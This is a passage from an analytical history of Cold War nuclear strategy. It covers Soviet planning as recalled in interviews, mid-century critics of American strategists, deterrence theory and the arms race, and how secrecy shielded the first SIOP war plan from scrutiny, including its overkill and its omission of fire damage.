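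American observers misread Soviet improvements in much the same way. In the 1960s a Soviet missile took five or six hours to fuel, and attaching the warhead took another two or three. Soviet officers doubted they could retaliate after an American attack, so they planned to pre-empt, that is, to strike first when they saw the Americans preparing to attack. By the mid-1970s some missiles could be launched in about a minute, so the Soviets could wait until American missiles were on their way before firing. Most American observers thought the faster launch was meant for pre-emption.

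Some errors made the Soviet Union look less dangerous than it was. Soviet political leaders renounced pre-emption around 1980, but the military apparently never gave up the option completely. Several senior American officials considered a pre-emptive Soviet strike unlikely, but Burr and Savranskaya point out that American moves in a crisis could have provoked one.

### Would the Soviets have accepted limits?

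The interviews broadly support Snyder's warning. One general said that until the early 1970s, the Soviet command system could release only massive strikes. Moscow therefore could not have answered a small American strike, meant as a signal, with a small long-range missile strike of its own, even if it had wanted to. In Europe, many Soviet missiles carried 400-kiloton warheads, so even a few would have done enormous damage.

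The Soviets publicly threatened a massive response to any nuclear attack, but from 1978 the General Staff privately considered smaller responses. If the Americans made 20 strikes, the Soviets might reply with 15 or 30, though planners thought it best to match the number and hit similar targets. One plan called for firing six missiles at Europe and two at the continental United States, so that the Americans could not confine the war to other countries' territory. The officers who worked on such plans did not know whether the plans would succeed, and senior officers of the missile force denied making any such plans.

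Vitalii Kataev had advised the Communist Party's leaders on defence for 18 years. Hines asked him what they would have done if three American missiles had hit isolated military targets in Siberia and the Far East. Kataev first repeated the official position, that even one warhead would bring a full response. When Hines asked again, Kataev paused for a long time and said he did not know. Since even an adviser so close to the leadership could not predict its decision, American planners had little reason to rely on their own predictions.

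### Who decided how many missiles to build?

Hines's most disputed finding is that Soviet defence industries were powerful enough to deliver more missiles than the military had requested. The interviewees said the industries did so because stopping production would disrupt factories and put people out of work. In July 1969 the country's top defence council met to choose between two new ICBMs and decided to build both. One officer recalled 12 ICBM programmes running at once. American analysts generally assumed instead that the military ordered weapons to suit its strategy, so they inferred the strategy from the weapons.

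If this is right, analysts who took each new missile as evidence of a plan for nuclear victory were often seeing the result of an industry protecting its own interests, and American restraint could have done little to slow the numerical build-up. Hines does think that American technology strongly influenced the kinds of weapons the Soviets developed. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence over force levels.

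The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Retired officers had reason to describe their plans as defensive and to blame industry for the waste, and Hines could not get useful archival documents for the years after 1960. Some independent support comes from an Afghan colonel who attended the Soviet General Staff Academy between 1973 and 1975 and copied down its lectures. These also favoured launching on warning of an attack over pre-empting at the intercontinental level.

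### Testing the idea of strategic culture

Critics object that strategic culture can explain any behaviour after the fact. Snyder's definition is open to this objection because it includes habitual behaviour, and calling an action habitual does not explain the habit. For example, the interviewees said the German surprise attack of June 1941 had influenced all Soviet planning. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, took it as a reason to strike first instead of waiting to be attacked. His opponents wanted missiles that could survive an attack, which is an equally natural lesson. An analyst who knew only that the Soviets remembered 1941 could not have predicted which policy they would choose.

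Predictions made in advance are a better test. Snyder's warning about limited war held up fairly well, as did Leites's conclusion, reached before the Cold War ended, that the Soviets doubted their ability to pre-empt and leaned towards launching under attack. Analysts who used Soviet military writings could also get close to the truth. *Soviet concepts and capabilities for limited nuclear war*, a report from the Soviet period, found that the Soviets were interested in limiting the use of nuclear weapons but rejected highly limited nuclear war.

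Even so, these predictions may have succeeded for reasons other than culture. A government with inaccurate missiles, huge warheads and an all-or-nothing command system would reject small nuclear strikes whatever its history. It would also have good reason to reject a nuclear war confined to Europe, which would spare the United States. And it might threaten massive retaliation because admitting that it would accept limits could make an American strike more likely. Schelling could have explained that threat without referring to Russian culture.

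The evidence from after Soviet capabilities improved is mixed. The General Staff began to study limited nuclear strikes after it had a more flexible command system, which suggests that technology mattered. Kataev said that the political and military leaders never accepted such strikes, which suggests that beliefs mattered too. But Hines also reports that by 1982 the Soviets had apparently accepted limited nuclear use in a European war. Snyder's caution that beliefs change slowly is consistent with this evidence, but it would also have been consistent with a faster or slower change.

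The concept of strategic culture also did not lead to a single policy. Snyder used it to question limited nuclear options, while the Hudson Institute (1981), in a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, used it to argue for a nuclear policy that would limit damage to the United States. *Strategic Culture*, an essay sympathetic to the approach, concedes that it lacks a defined set of assumptions. Gray, in *Strategic culture as context*, defended the early work and complained that later scholars seemed mainly interested in what was researchable. Tellis, in *Understanding Strategic Cultures in the Asia-Pacific*, proposes combining culture with the usual analysis of power and interests. His approach is more promising for the Soviet case because analysts would have to ask what Soviet missiles and the Soviet command system allowed before attributing the country's choices to Russian history.

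## Did critics see the weaknesses at the time, and were they answered?

Decades before Hines interviewed Soviet officers, critics complained that American strategists were planning against an enemy they had invented. They also objected to calculations based on quantities nobody could measure, and to political advice presented as science.

### Blackett and the perfect attacker

Patrick Blackett, whose 1956 assessment of the nuclear balance had suffered from his lack of secret information, attacked the American strategists in 1961. His article, *Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking*, appeared in Encounter and was reprinted in his *Studies of War* (1962). He objected to the view, chiefly Wohlstetter's, that the Soviet Union might find a surprise attack worthwhile. That view requires Soviet leaders to be malicious enough to risk enormous losses in order to destroy the United States,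 and able to plan and carry out a very complicated attack almost perfectly. Blackett thought the strategists had simply assumed both the malice and the ability. If he was right, the vulnerability of American bombers did not make an attack likely, and the balance was less delicate than Wohlstetter claimed. In Britain, The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) welcomed the article and declared that the deterrents on both sides "really deter".

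Wohlstetter had partly answered this in 1958, when he named Blackett among those who believed in an automatic balance. He complained that such writers put "artificial constraints" on how the Soviets would use their weapons. They assumed, for example, that Soviet bombers would refuel over Canada and cross the American radar line in a mass, which would give plenty of warning. A planner who wants to know whether a force would survive has to look for the attack that would destroy it, even if the enemy might never try it.

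This is a good defence of using a perfect attacker to find weak points, such as bases outside radar cover, but it gives no reason to expect the attack. Brodie, a "true believer" in deterrence according to Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, came to side with Blackett on this. He later wrote that he had never accepted that the balance was delicate, because people shrink from monumental risks unless they have much stronger motives than Wohlstetter had described. The Soviet interviews mostly support Brodie, although the officers' plans for pre-emption meant that even a cautious Soviet government could have been dangerous in a crisis.

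Other critics turned the complaint into a theory of the arms race. Wohlstetter (1974) summarised the theory in *Rivals, But No "Race"* as the claim that Americans overestimate future Soviet forces, prepare for something even worse, and discover their mistake only after committing the money. He replied that Americans had underestimated those forces in the 1960s, but this does not answer the objection to preparing for an enemy worse than the one analysts expected.

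### Who was competent to judge?

Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist, had studied the effects of bombing during the Second World War and later became chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence. In 1962 he argued that nobody could reduce war to analysis. Nobody could study repeated nuclear wars the way operations researchers had studied repeated convoys, and the course of such a war would depend on frightened people making decisions with poor information. He concluded that calculation could not replace the judgement of those responsible. Hitch and Enthoven had already conceded much of this, but did not think unaided judgement was any safer.

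Wohlstetter questioned the critics' qualifications. In a 1963 article, *Scientists, Seers and Strategy*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the scientists who had founded the international Pugwash conferences on disarmament had done "any empirical study of military operations likely in a nuclear war". He had a point, because a physicist who understands how a bomb works may not know how long it takes to evacuate a bomber base. Blackett's mistake about hydrogen bombs also supported Wohlstetter's argument.

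But the argument was a weak answer to Blackett and Zuckerman, because both had done operational research in an actual war. Howard and Rhode credit Blackett with "not so much technical expertise as hard common sense and powerful reason" on strategy, and suggest that some other eminent scientists lacked these qualities. Brodie, a political scientist, doubted the competence of the strategists themselves. He complained that colleagues trained in economics often had little feeling for politics or history.

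The political scientist Philip Green ridiculed Wohlstetter's use of the word "empirical". He argued that computers did not make a study of nuclear war any more empirical than the philosopher Bertrand Russell's opinions, because nobody had data on one. That criticism is fair for any study that tried to predict how a nuclear war would go, but too sweeping for the air base study, which used measured distances and known costs.

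### Rapoport's objection to the numbers

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and leading game theorist, understood the mathematics. Tomas Rangil (2006) places him in the same group of conflict researchers as Schelling. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport objected that strategists relied on values and probabilities that nobody could measure. To compare two risky policies, a strategist has to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. We can estimate the probability of a car accident from past accidents, but no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. There is also no agreed scale for the loss of a city. The strategist must therefore supply the numbers himself, so his recommendation will reflect his own preferences, including moral ones he may not have stated.

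Suppose a government in a crisis fears that its enemy is about to attack. If it waits, it will suffer damage scored at 100 with probability q, and none otherwise. If it strikes first, it will suffer only the enemy's weakened retaliation. An adviser who expects the retaliation to do damage of 60 would recommend striking only if q is above 60 per cent, while one who expects damage of 30 would recommend it if q is above 30 per cent. If q seems to be around 45 per cent, the two advisers will disagree about whether to start a nuclear war, and no observation made beforehand can settle which of them is right.

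The U.S. Naval Institute account reported estimates that the United States might accept from two million to almost 100 million casualties in a nuclear exchange if the Soviet provocation were extreme. If Soviet tolerance was equally uncertain, nobody could say how large a deterrent had to be. By Enthoven and Smith's figures, 200 one-megaton warheads would kill about 52 million Soviet citizens. That would be far more than necessary if the Soviet limit were two million, but too few if it were close to 100 million.

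Many strategists, including Wohlstetter, answered that they did not use game theory. Kahn wrote in an exchange about his book *On Thermonuclear War* that he had made no use of formal game theory in it, and that game theory's contribution to real problems was "at best a very small part of what is necessary". Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations who defended strategic studies in 1968, pointed out that most civilian strategists had never used it. This is a good reply to people who blamed game theory for nuclear strategy. Rapoport's objection is broader, because it applies to anyone who weighs the harm a war would do against its likelihood, whether or not they use game theory.

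A better answer is that some conclusions do not depend on the exact numbers. In the example, if the enemy shelters its weapons so well that its retaliation would do damage of 95, striking first makes sense only if q is above 95 per cent. Making retaliatory weapons harder to destroy therefore reduces the temptation to strike first, whatever the value of q. The general case for secure second-strike forces holds despite Rapoport's objection, but the objection does defeat claims about how many warheads are enough or how much risk a government should run over Berlin.

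In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled hoping that game theory might be redirected towards practical applications, and said he now thought he had been mistaken.

### Did strategists leave out morality?

Rapoport also thought that strategic reasoning left no room for conscience. Bull replied that strategists were about as sensitive to moral questions as other educated people, and that a technical study could leave such questions for others to decide. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) offers evidence for both positions. It finds that people at RAND rarely discussed ethics and used almost no moral language in their work, but that players made moral judgements during the political war games RAND ran in the mid-1950s. Bull was therefore right that the analysts were not indifferent, but an official who read only their cost comparisons would not have learned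 what troubled them.

In principle, a mathematical model can include moral concern by having a player assign a negative value to deaths on the other side. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books (1970) observed that the usual examples assumed simple self-interest on both sides, and thought game theory would be more relevant to social relations if it could allow for subtler motives. But adding such motives gives the analyst another value to measure, and Rapoport's original objection was that such values are difficult to measure.

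### Philip Green and the politics of expertise

Philip Green set out the most detailed case against the strategists in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (Dissent, January 1964) and developed it in a book, *Deadly Logic* (1966). He argued that because the strategists cited their academic expertise in support of nuclear deterrence, a casual reader would think that only biased or ignorant people opposed it. But in his view their methods could not show that deterrence was the best policy, so they must have chosen it on other grounds. He concluded that they were using the language of science to describe a political choice.

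He had good examples of weak methods. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" nuclear attack on the United States ranged from 2 million to 90 million, and he didn't justify the figures he chose. Kahn was confident that the country could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or mass casualties if each occurred alone. But he admitted that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study", and he had doubts about what would happen if they all occurred together, as they would in a nuclear war.

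Philip Green was more respectful of Schelling, whose experiments he thought showed real differences between game theory and the way people play games. But the volunteers who split $100 evenly came from the same culture and had no quarrel with one another. They may have agreed because they already thought alike, so their agreement tells us little about Americans and Russians. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had run similar experiments in which he provoked something like real hostility, and reached tentative conclusions opposite to Schelling's. Green asked why anyone should base policy on one set of experiments and ignore the other.

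He also objected to calling deterrence "rational". If we assume that a country values only what deterrence protects, then deterrence is rational for it, but the assumption already contains that conclusion. For deterrence to work, most leaders of every major nuclear power would have to pursue its aims consistently and be well informed about how to achieve them. In *Morals and Strategy*, a letter about RAND's work, Ritner similarly asked how far RAND's methods could influence the thinking of Lyndon Johnson, Charles de Gaulle or Chou En-lai, who would rarely understand them.

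Game theorists have a partial answer to the complaint about rationality. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. A procedurally rational leader coolly weighs the advantages and disadvantages of every option. An instrumentally rational leader only has to do what he thinks will further his goals, and those goals may be foolish, emotional or based on false information. Most game theorists assume only the instrumental kind, which describes ordinary people fairly well.

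This answer leaves the theory able to predict very little on its own. Zagare accepts that instrumental rationality is a tautology, though a useful one. An analyst still has to find out what Soviet leaders wanted and believed, and two analysts who disagree about that can use the same theory to recommend opposite policies. Zagare compares them to two economists who share a model but expect different growth rates. That is a reasonable description of theory, but it also means that Philip Green was right to deny that the theory could determine the policy.

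Philip Green's conclusion about the strategists' motives is less secure. A bad argument for deterrence does not prove that its author had already decided on deterrence for political reasons. David Singer, who favoured disarmament, used the strategists' own methods to argue for it, and Green thought Singer ended up making a better case against it. Green blamed the bias of the methods, but disarmament may also have had real difficulties that any careful analysis would have found.

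Bull was unusually placed to answer Philip Green because he had himself criticised attempts to turn international relations into a science. He defended strategic studies on the more modest ground that governments already had nuclear weapons and somebody had to think carefully about what to do with them. This argument justifies the work but not the authority some strategists claimed for it. Philip Green thought that any competent intellectual could follow the main issues, and that false claims to expertise shut the public out of a debate it could join. He made an exception for classified material, which was a large exception in a debate about nuclear war.

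### Why did the arms race continue?

Later scholars could test deterrence theory against what governments had done. Zagare maintains that the classical theory is empirically inaccurate as well as logically inconsistent. He rejects, for example, the view of most of its supporters that equal strength was enough to make deterrence succeed. But the historical evidence can be hard to interpret. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing published a large study of international crises. Zagare reads it as showing that deterrence usually fails when both sides would rather back down than fight, as in the game of chicken. His critic Fred Lawson cites the same study to argue that chicken produces cooperation more reliably than the prisoner's dilemma does.

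The arms race is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the United States spent the 1970s improving its ability to destroy Soviet missiles and submarines. In the 1980s Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, among others, argued that nobody could win a war between two countries with secure second-strike forces. According to *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023), this was supposed to mean that extra weapons would bring no advantage, so states would have little reason to race. They would also rarely gain from challenging the status quo, because the side defending it usually cares more about the outcome.

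Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which uses declassified records from 1969 to 1979, argues that political leaders wanted the nuclear competition. Another explanation is that the armed services, Congress and industry pushed them into it. In Green's account, the leaders doubted that their forces would stay secure as technology improved. They also worried that Soviet leaders might believe they could win a nuclear war, since a government that wrongly thinks it has the advantage will take more risks in a crisis. It was also often unclear who was defending the status quo. Over Berlin, for example, both sides could believe that they were. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, concludes there may be a "yawning" gap between nuclear theory and practice.

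In the same roundtable, Scott Sagan objected that Jervis and Waltz had been telling governments what they ought to do, and that they accepted the United States had not done it. When Jervis insisted that mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other after being attacked, "is a fact, not a policy", he was criticising American officials for trying to escape it. Sagan thought a better test was whether American counterforce weapons had made an accidental war more likely. Brendan Green replied that prescriptive theories still make predictions. On his account, if there is no rational alternative to a theory's advice, governments that ignore it must have irrational reasons, but he had found officials with sensible reasons for competing.

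His evidence weakens the claim that only foolishness or bureaucratic pressure could explain the arms race. But officials can have sensible reasons for a policy that leaves everyone worse off, as the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Sagan's test is closer to what Jervis cared about, though it is hard to carry out and may give mixed results. For instance, American anti-submarine forces threatened part of the Soviet second strike. According to Sagan, they also drove Soviet submarines away from American coasts, which gave American bombers more time to escape. Brendan Green accepted the general point but noted that some of the submarines never stopped patrolling near those coasts.

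Avey points out that the newer critics still accept the theory's main prediction, that major war between nuclear-armed states is unlikely.

### Wilson on stability and the weapons contractors

In *Strange Stability*, Wilson (2025) returns to Philip Green's question of where the strategists' policies came from, starting with their vocabulary. "Deterrence" came from criminology, where reformers since the eighteenth century had argued that quick and certain punishment prevented more crime than severe punishment did. Lawyers helped bring the term into nuclear policy. Senator Brien McMahon, a former head of the Justice Department's criminal division, used it in September 1951 while asking Congress for thousands of cheap atomic weapons. In 1954 Kaufmann argued that the threat of massive retaliation was not credible and that America should "fit the punishment to the crime". According to Wilson,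 "stability" was another metaphor from outside strategy.

The origin of a word doesn't determine whether an argument that uses it is sound. Submarines that nobody can find reduce the temptation to strike first, whatever we call the result. Wilson's more serious charge, made in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, is that strategists applied the idea of stability flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many prominent scientific advisers were known for their independence but represented powerful military institutions, including successful weapons contractors, under arrangements often hidden from the public. Wilson says that they always argued for more research to make better weapons, sometimes without realising whose interests they were serving.

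Wilson's main example is disarmament. The advisers argued that it would be impossible to verify and also unstable, because the first country to rearm would gain a great advantage. Wilson calls this argument very convenient for the research organisations they represented. It may also have been correct, since ten hidden missiles matter much more if the other side has none than if it has a thousand. To show that interest influenced the advice, Wilson needs cases where advisers changed what they meant by stability to suit a project, or ignored an equally good argument that would have hurt their sponsors.

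Brendan Green looked for evidence that the defence industry had influenced the preferences of the executive branch and Congress, and found little. He acknowledged that scholars using other sources might find more. Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to the roundtable, thought he had underestimated the role of businesses and defence intellectuals. Both could be right, since contractors might have shaped what scientific advisers recommended without determining what presidents wanted.

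The physicists who opposed the Safeguard missile defence in 1969 were trying to stop a weapon, which seems to contradict Wilson's theory. He could reply that opposing deployment is compatible with supporting more research. But if the theory fits both opposing a weapon and supporting one, neither is much evidence for or against it. A better test would compare advisers who had contractor ties with equally well-informed advisers who had none.

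## How did secrecy keep the war plans from being checked?

The critics of the early 1960s could read what strategists published, but not the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which American forces would have carried out in a nuclear war. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) dates the first newspaper mention of the plan to December 1973, thirteen years after the Pentagon adopted it.

### How planners built the first SIOP

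By the late 1950s several American commands had nuclear weapons and their own plans for using them, and the plans often covered the same targets. In August 1960 Eisenhower agreed that one staff should draw up a single target list and a single plan. The staff worked at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and most of its members were SAC officers. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that the Joint Chiefs would find it very hard to review a plan that another agency had made. One argument for basing the staff in Omaha was that SAC had the computers, but in October the Navy found that SAC used them for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work.

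The planners started from a list of about 4,100 installations, such as airfields, headquarters and factories. They chose some 2,600 and grouped those close together so that one aiming point could cover several. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) gives a total of 1,043 aiming points, with 706 in the Soviet Union and the others in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. By April 1961, when the plan took effect, there were 1,060.

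Next the planners worked out how many weapons to send. The Joint Chiefs wanted at least a 75 per cent chance that the weapons needed for each target would arrive. The planners averaged 85 per cent, and for more than 200 aiming points they required 95 per cent or more. Suppose one weapon is enough to destroy a target, and each bomber has a 60 per cent chance of getting through. Two bombers give an 84 per cent chance that at least one arrives (1 − 0.4²), which meets the Chiefs' minimum, but reaching 95 per cent takes four bombers.

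The Chiefs also wanted a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to nuclear targets. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told McNamara that accepting 70 per cent would halve the force required, while insisting on 99 per cent would double it. His arithmetic is correct. If some number of weapons leaves a target with a 10 per cent chance of surviving, twice as many leave it with a 1 per cent chance (0.1² = 0.01), and half as many leave it with about a 30 per cent chance (0.3² ≈ 0.1).

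The full force would have delivered 3,240 weapons, and the part kept on alert 1,706. The historian Fred Kaplan put the full force's explosive power at 7,847 megatons. McNamara's later standard, assured destruction, required only about 200 one-megaton warheads to reach their targets. In February 1961 McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three weapons of 80 kilotons each, compared with 22 kilotons for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

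Some of this redundancy was sensible, because bombers and early missiles were unreliable and a Soviet attack might destroy many of them first. But the planners counted any weapon that missed its target as having done no damage. Burke pointed out that the misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

### Kistiakowsky's inspection

The plan's makers created a special secrecy category for it, Extremely Sensitive Information. Burr thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the SIOP itself, which seems to have been largely a stack of sheets giving the route and timing of each bomber and missile. Officials received briefings instead. Eden's *Response to My Critics* (2006) describes these as a rapid series of slides with very little time for questions. When somebody at one briefing asked how many people the attack would kill, the officer replied that he was talking about "counter-military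 operations" and carried on.

George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who was Eisenhower's science adviser, got further. He went to Omaha in November 1960 with a letter from the president that gave him roughly the authority of a secretary of defense. George Rathjens, who later opposed Wohlstetter over Safeguard, went with him. Rathjens recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the Navy had instigated the visit because it feared the Air Force would use the plan to strengthen its position. The Navy therefore had its own interest in what Kistiakowsky found.

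The briefers in Omaha stressed how objective their procedure was, but *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* describes so many steps of judgement that the machine calculations hardly mattered. The staff computed two very important parts of the plan, then redid them by hand. Kistiakowsky thought this did little harm while the planners had weapons to spare, but the same methods, applied to the smaller force that might survive a Soviet attack, could produce false "evidence" that the United States needed more weapons.

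Kistiakowsky also concluded that the required levels of damage led to overkill. The target list was the same whether the United States struck first or second, so in retaliation five weapons might go to an airfield whose bombers had already left. He still advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect as the best available and to revise the rules for later versions. Eisenhower said the plan "frightened the devil out of me", but he had approved its basic approach earlier that year and had two months left in office.

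Senior officers made similar criticisms. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that fallout from so many weapons could endanger his own side. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan would attack China even if China was not in the war. Power was unimpressed and decided to keep following the existing guidance.

Cleared insiders had found the plan's main faults within a few months, but secrecy left them with nobody to appeal to except a few officials who already knew. Secrecy was only partly to blame, since Eisenhower knew enough to be frightened and had the power to reject the plan.

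### Ellsberg's question

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst on loan to the Pentagon, had studied nuclear command in the Pacific. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg, 2009), he recalls briefing McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's new national security adviser, in January 1961, when Ellsberg was not yet thirty. Bundy learned the outlines of the president's war plan from him, along with other things that few civilians knew. For example, the plan called for attacks on cities however the war began, and Eisenhower had secretly authorised regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington.

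That spring Ellsberg drafted a question for the Joint Chiefs about how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Air Force officers who were themselves war planners had assured him that nobody had ever worked this out. He hoped the Chiefs would have to admit it, which would help McNamara change the plan. Instead the Chiefs answered promptly, and the White House then asked them about deaths in the rest of the world.

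| Estimate for the full force | Deaths in the Soviet Union and China | Deaths elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Chiefs' answers, as Ellsberg recalls them | 275 million at first, 325 million within six months | about 300 million |
| Joint Chiefs' report on Berlin, June 1961 | 212 million | 2.6 million in Poland |

Ellsberg's figure for other countries is made up of about 100 million people in Eastern Europe, up to 100 million in Western Europe (depending on the wind), and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India. His total is roughly 600 million. Burr (2023) has not found the document, though many Pentagon records from those years remain unprocessed. Burr contrasts the 600 million with the 212 million in the declassified report, but the two totals cover different countries. For the Soviet Union and China alone, Ellsberg's figures are about 30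 to 50 per cent higher than the report's. Kaplan, who read some of the Navy's files, gave 285 million for those two countries, which lends Ellsberg's memory some support.

The June 1961 report became public only in 2011. According to Burr in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the report also estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic attack forces. The plan could therefore kill half the Soviet population and still leave the Soviet Union able to devastate the United States.

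### Why the planners left out fire

All these estimates were probably too low, because the planners calculated damage from blast and ignored fire. A nuclear explosion crushes buildings with a pressure wave and ignites paper, wood and furnishings with a flash of heat. A large weapon starts fires over such a wide area at once that they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar, studied the omission in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). In her example, a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon would set 40 to 65 square miles on fire.

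According to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), Eden considers it very conservative to say that fire would double the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on weapons effects, estimated that fire would reach two to five times as far as blast, and so cover 4 to 25 times the area. Deaths would not rise in proportion, because much of the extra area would be open country or within range of another weapon. Planners who ignore fire will send more weapons than they need for the required damage and kill more people than they expect.

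The planners had heard about the danger of fire. In 1952 Brodie, Hitch and a RAND colleague warned officials up to President Truman that a five-megaton bomb could cause a firestorm four miles out. In 1960 Burke, Kistiakowsky and Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, all objected to counting only blast damage. The Omaha staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms were unpredictable and "may or may not occur".

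Eden's explanation is that organisations get better at solving the problems they have already chosen. As the Belfer Center's *Whole World on Fire* summarises it, the Air Force believed in precision bombing, so it learned to predict how blast would damage particular structures. By the early 1950s its analysts had a system for rating how well each kind of target would withstand blast. For a 1953 test in Nevada, testers made a house highly resistant to fire so they could measure how blast affected it. Such tests improved blast predictions but taught the planners little about fire, and the planners then cited the uncertainty about fire as a reason to leave it out.

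The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), reviewing *Whole World on Fire* in Physics Today, accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy to hide the horror of nuclear war. But she had looked for signs that the military was especially sensitive about fire, or afraid that the public would see its calculations, and found none. Zimmerman's own explanation, bureaucratic inertia, is close to hers.

Zimmerman's technical objections are better. He argued that skilled planners would nearly always explode a weapon in the air, which extends the reach of the blast, but the planners of the first SIOP assumed that every weapon would explode on the ground. He also argued that blast destroyed a larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. But that bomb was small by later standards, and he himself thinks that weapons well above 100 kilotons are mainly incendiary. He is right that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably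 before the 1980s, but planners should have responded by giving a wide range for fire damage instead of setting it at zero. Eden admits that she treated the science as settled while some specialists still disputed it.

Secrecy made the error harder to correct, even though the physics was public. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, published maps in Scientific American in 1950 comparing the effects of small and very large bombs. Scientists outside the government could know that large weapons cause enormous fires without knowing that the war planners ignored those fires. John Morse, a naval officer at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 1957 that a Pentagon study had criticised planners for overlooking such additional effects and had concluded that smaller weapons would be enough. By his account, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

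### What the secrecy protected

The military had good reason to hide much of the plan. The first weapons to arrive were supposed to destroy air defences and open corridors for the bombers that followed. If the Soviets had known the routes and times, they could have moved their defences or attacked particular bases first. The Soviets did not need to know such details to be deterred.

Other secrets had little or no value to an enemy. Knowing that American planners had left fire out of their damage estimates would not have helped the Soviet Union defend its cities, and might have made the threat more frightening. The estimates of deaths in Finland, Austria and India mattered mainly to governments that had never been asked whether they accepted the risk. By keeping such facts secret, the Pentagon protected the plan from objections.

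Habit also explains some of the secrecy. In the 1990s, censors were still deleting statements that the plan had been aimed at the Soviet Union and China. *Declassification at the Pentagon* (Unredacted, 2020), from the National Security Archive, describes a document from McNamara's files that reviewers cut heavily, although the State Department had published most of it decades earlier. The Archive campaigns for disclosure and picks examples that support its case, but anyone can check this one by comparing the censored and published versions.

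### Later attempts to control the plan

McNamara went to Omaha two weeks after taking office, and the destruction and fallout expected from the war plan disturbed him. The revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 with five main options, some of which spared cities at first. One insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation". The new guidance still required a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and the planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area.

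The Omaha staff reasonably objected to McNamara's approach because they doubted that Soviet leaders would spare American cities in return, or that communications would survive well enough for anyone to control a selective war. This was a reason not to rely on limited options, but it did not justify the number of weapons on each target. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), that number kept growing because the planners added Soviet nuclear sites to the target list as American intelligence found them, and then asked for more warheads to cover them.

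President Nixon was the first to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options. In 1971, four of the existing options required between 3,200 and 4,200 weapons each, according to the National Security Archive. Three years later the Joint Chiefs showed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a "limited" plan to use 200 weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility*, a review of a later book by Kaplan, repeats his report that Kissinger screamed, "Are you out of your minds?" Presidents Carter and Reagan then ordered the planners to reduce civilian casualties, but the studies that followed are still secret, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

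Civilian scrutiny did not always push towards restraint. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff criticised the SIOP and offered an alternative. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) outlines his plan for a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. The attack might have killed far fewer people than the SIOP, but a president might also have been more willing to order it.

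Frank Miller and other Pentagon civilians began the most thorough review of the plan in the late 1980s, near the end of the Cold War. The Arms Control Association credits them with deep cuts in the number of strategic weapons. They found rules that assigned four or more weapons to one target to make sure it was destroyed. A former senior official complained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* that the planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole". The Roanoke Times' *U.S. Reduces Nuclear-War Target List* (1991) reported that a two-year review had removed 1,000 to 2,000 targets, perhaps more, from a list of about 8,500. According to Nukestrat's *The Phoenix Study*, Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, ordered a cut of 2,500 targets.

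Planners would have dropped some of these targets anyway, because Eastern Europe was no longer communist. But the rules about multiple weapons had been just as wasteful in 1961. Miller's group was able to check the plan effectively while it remained secret. The group had the same kind of clearance as Kistiakowsky, but it had years rather than three days, and a secretary of defense who would act on the results.

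Even then, the planners did not start counting fire damage. During the 1980s, the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a way to predict it, which they considered as reliable as the predictions for blast. In the early 1990s, Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. He had access to all of Brode's findings but saw no need to measure fire, which he called "gravy", because it would only make the destruction worse.

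## What did measurement do to the war in Vietnam?

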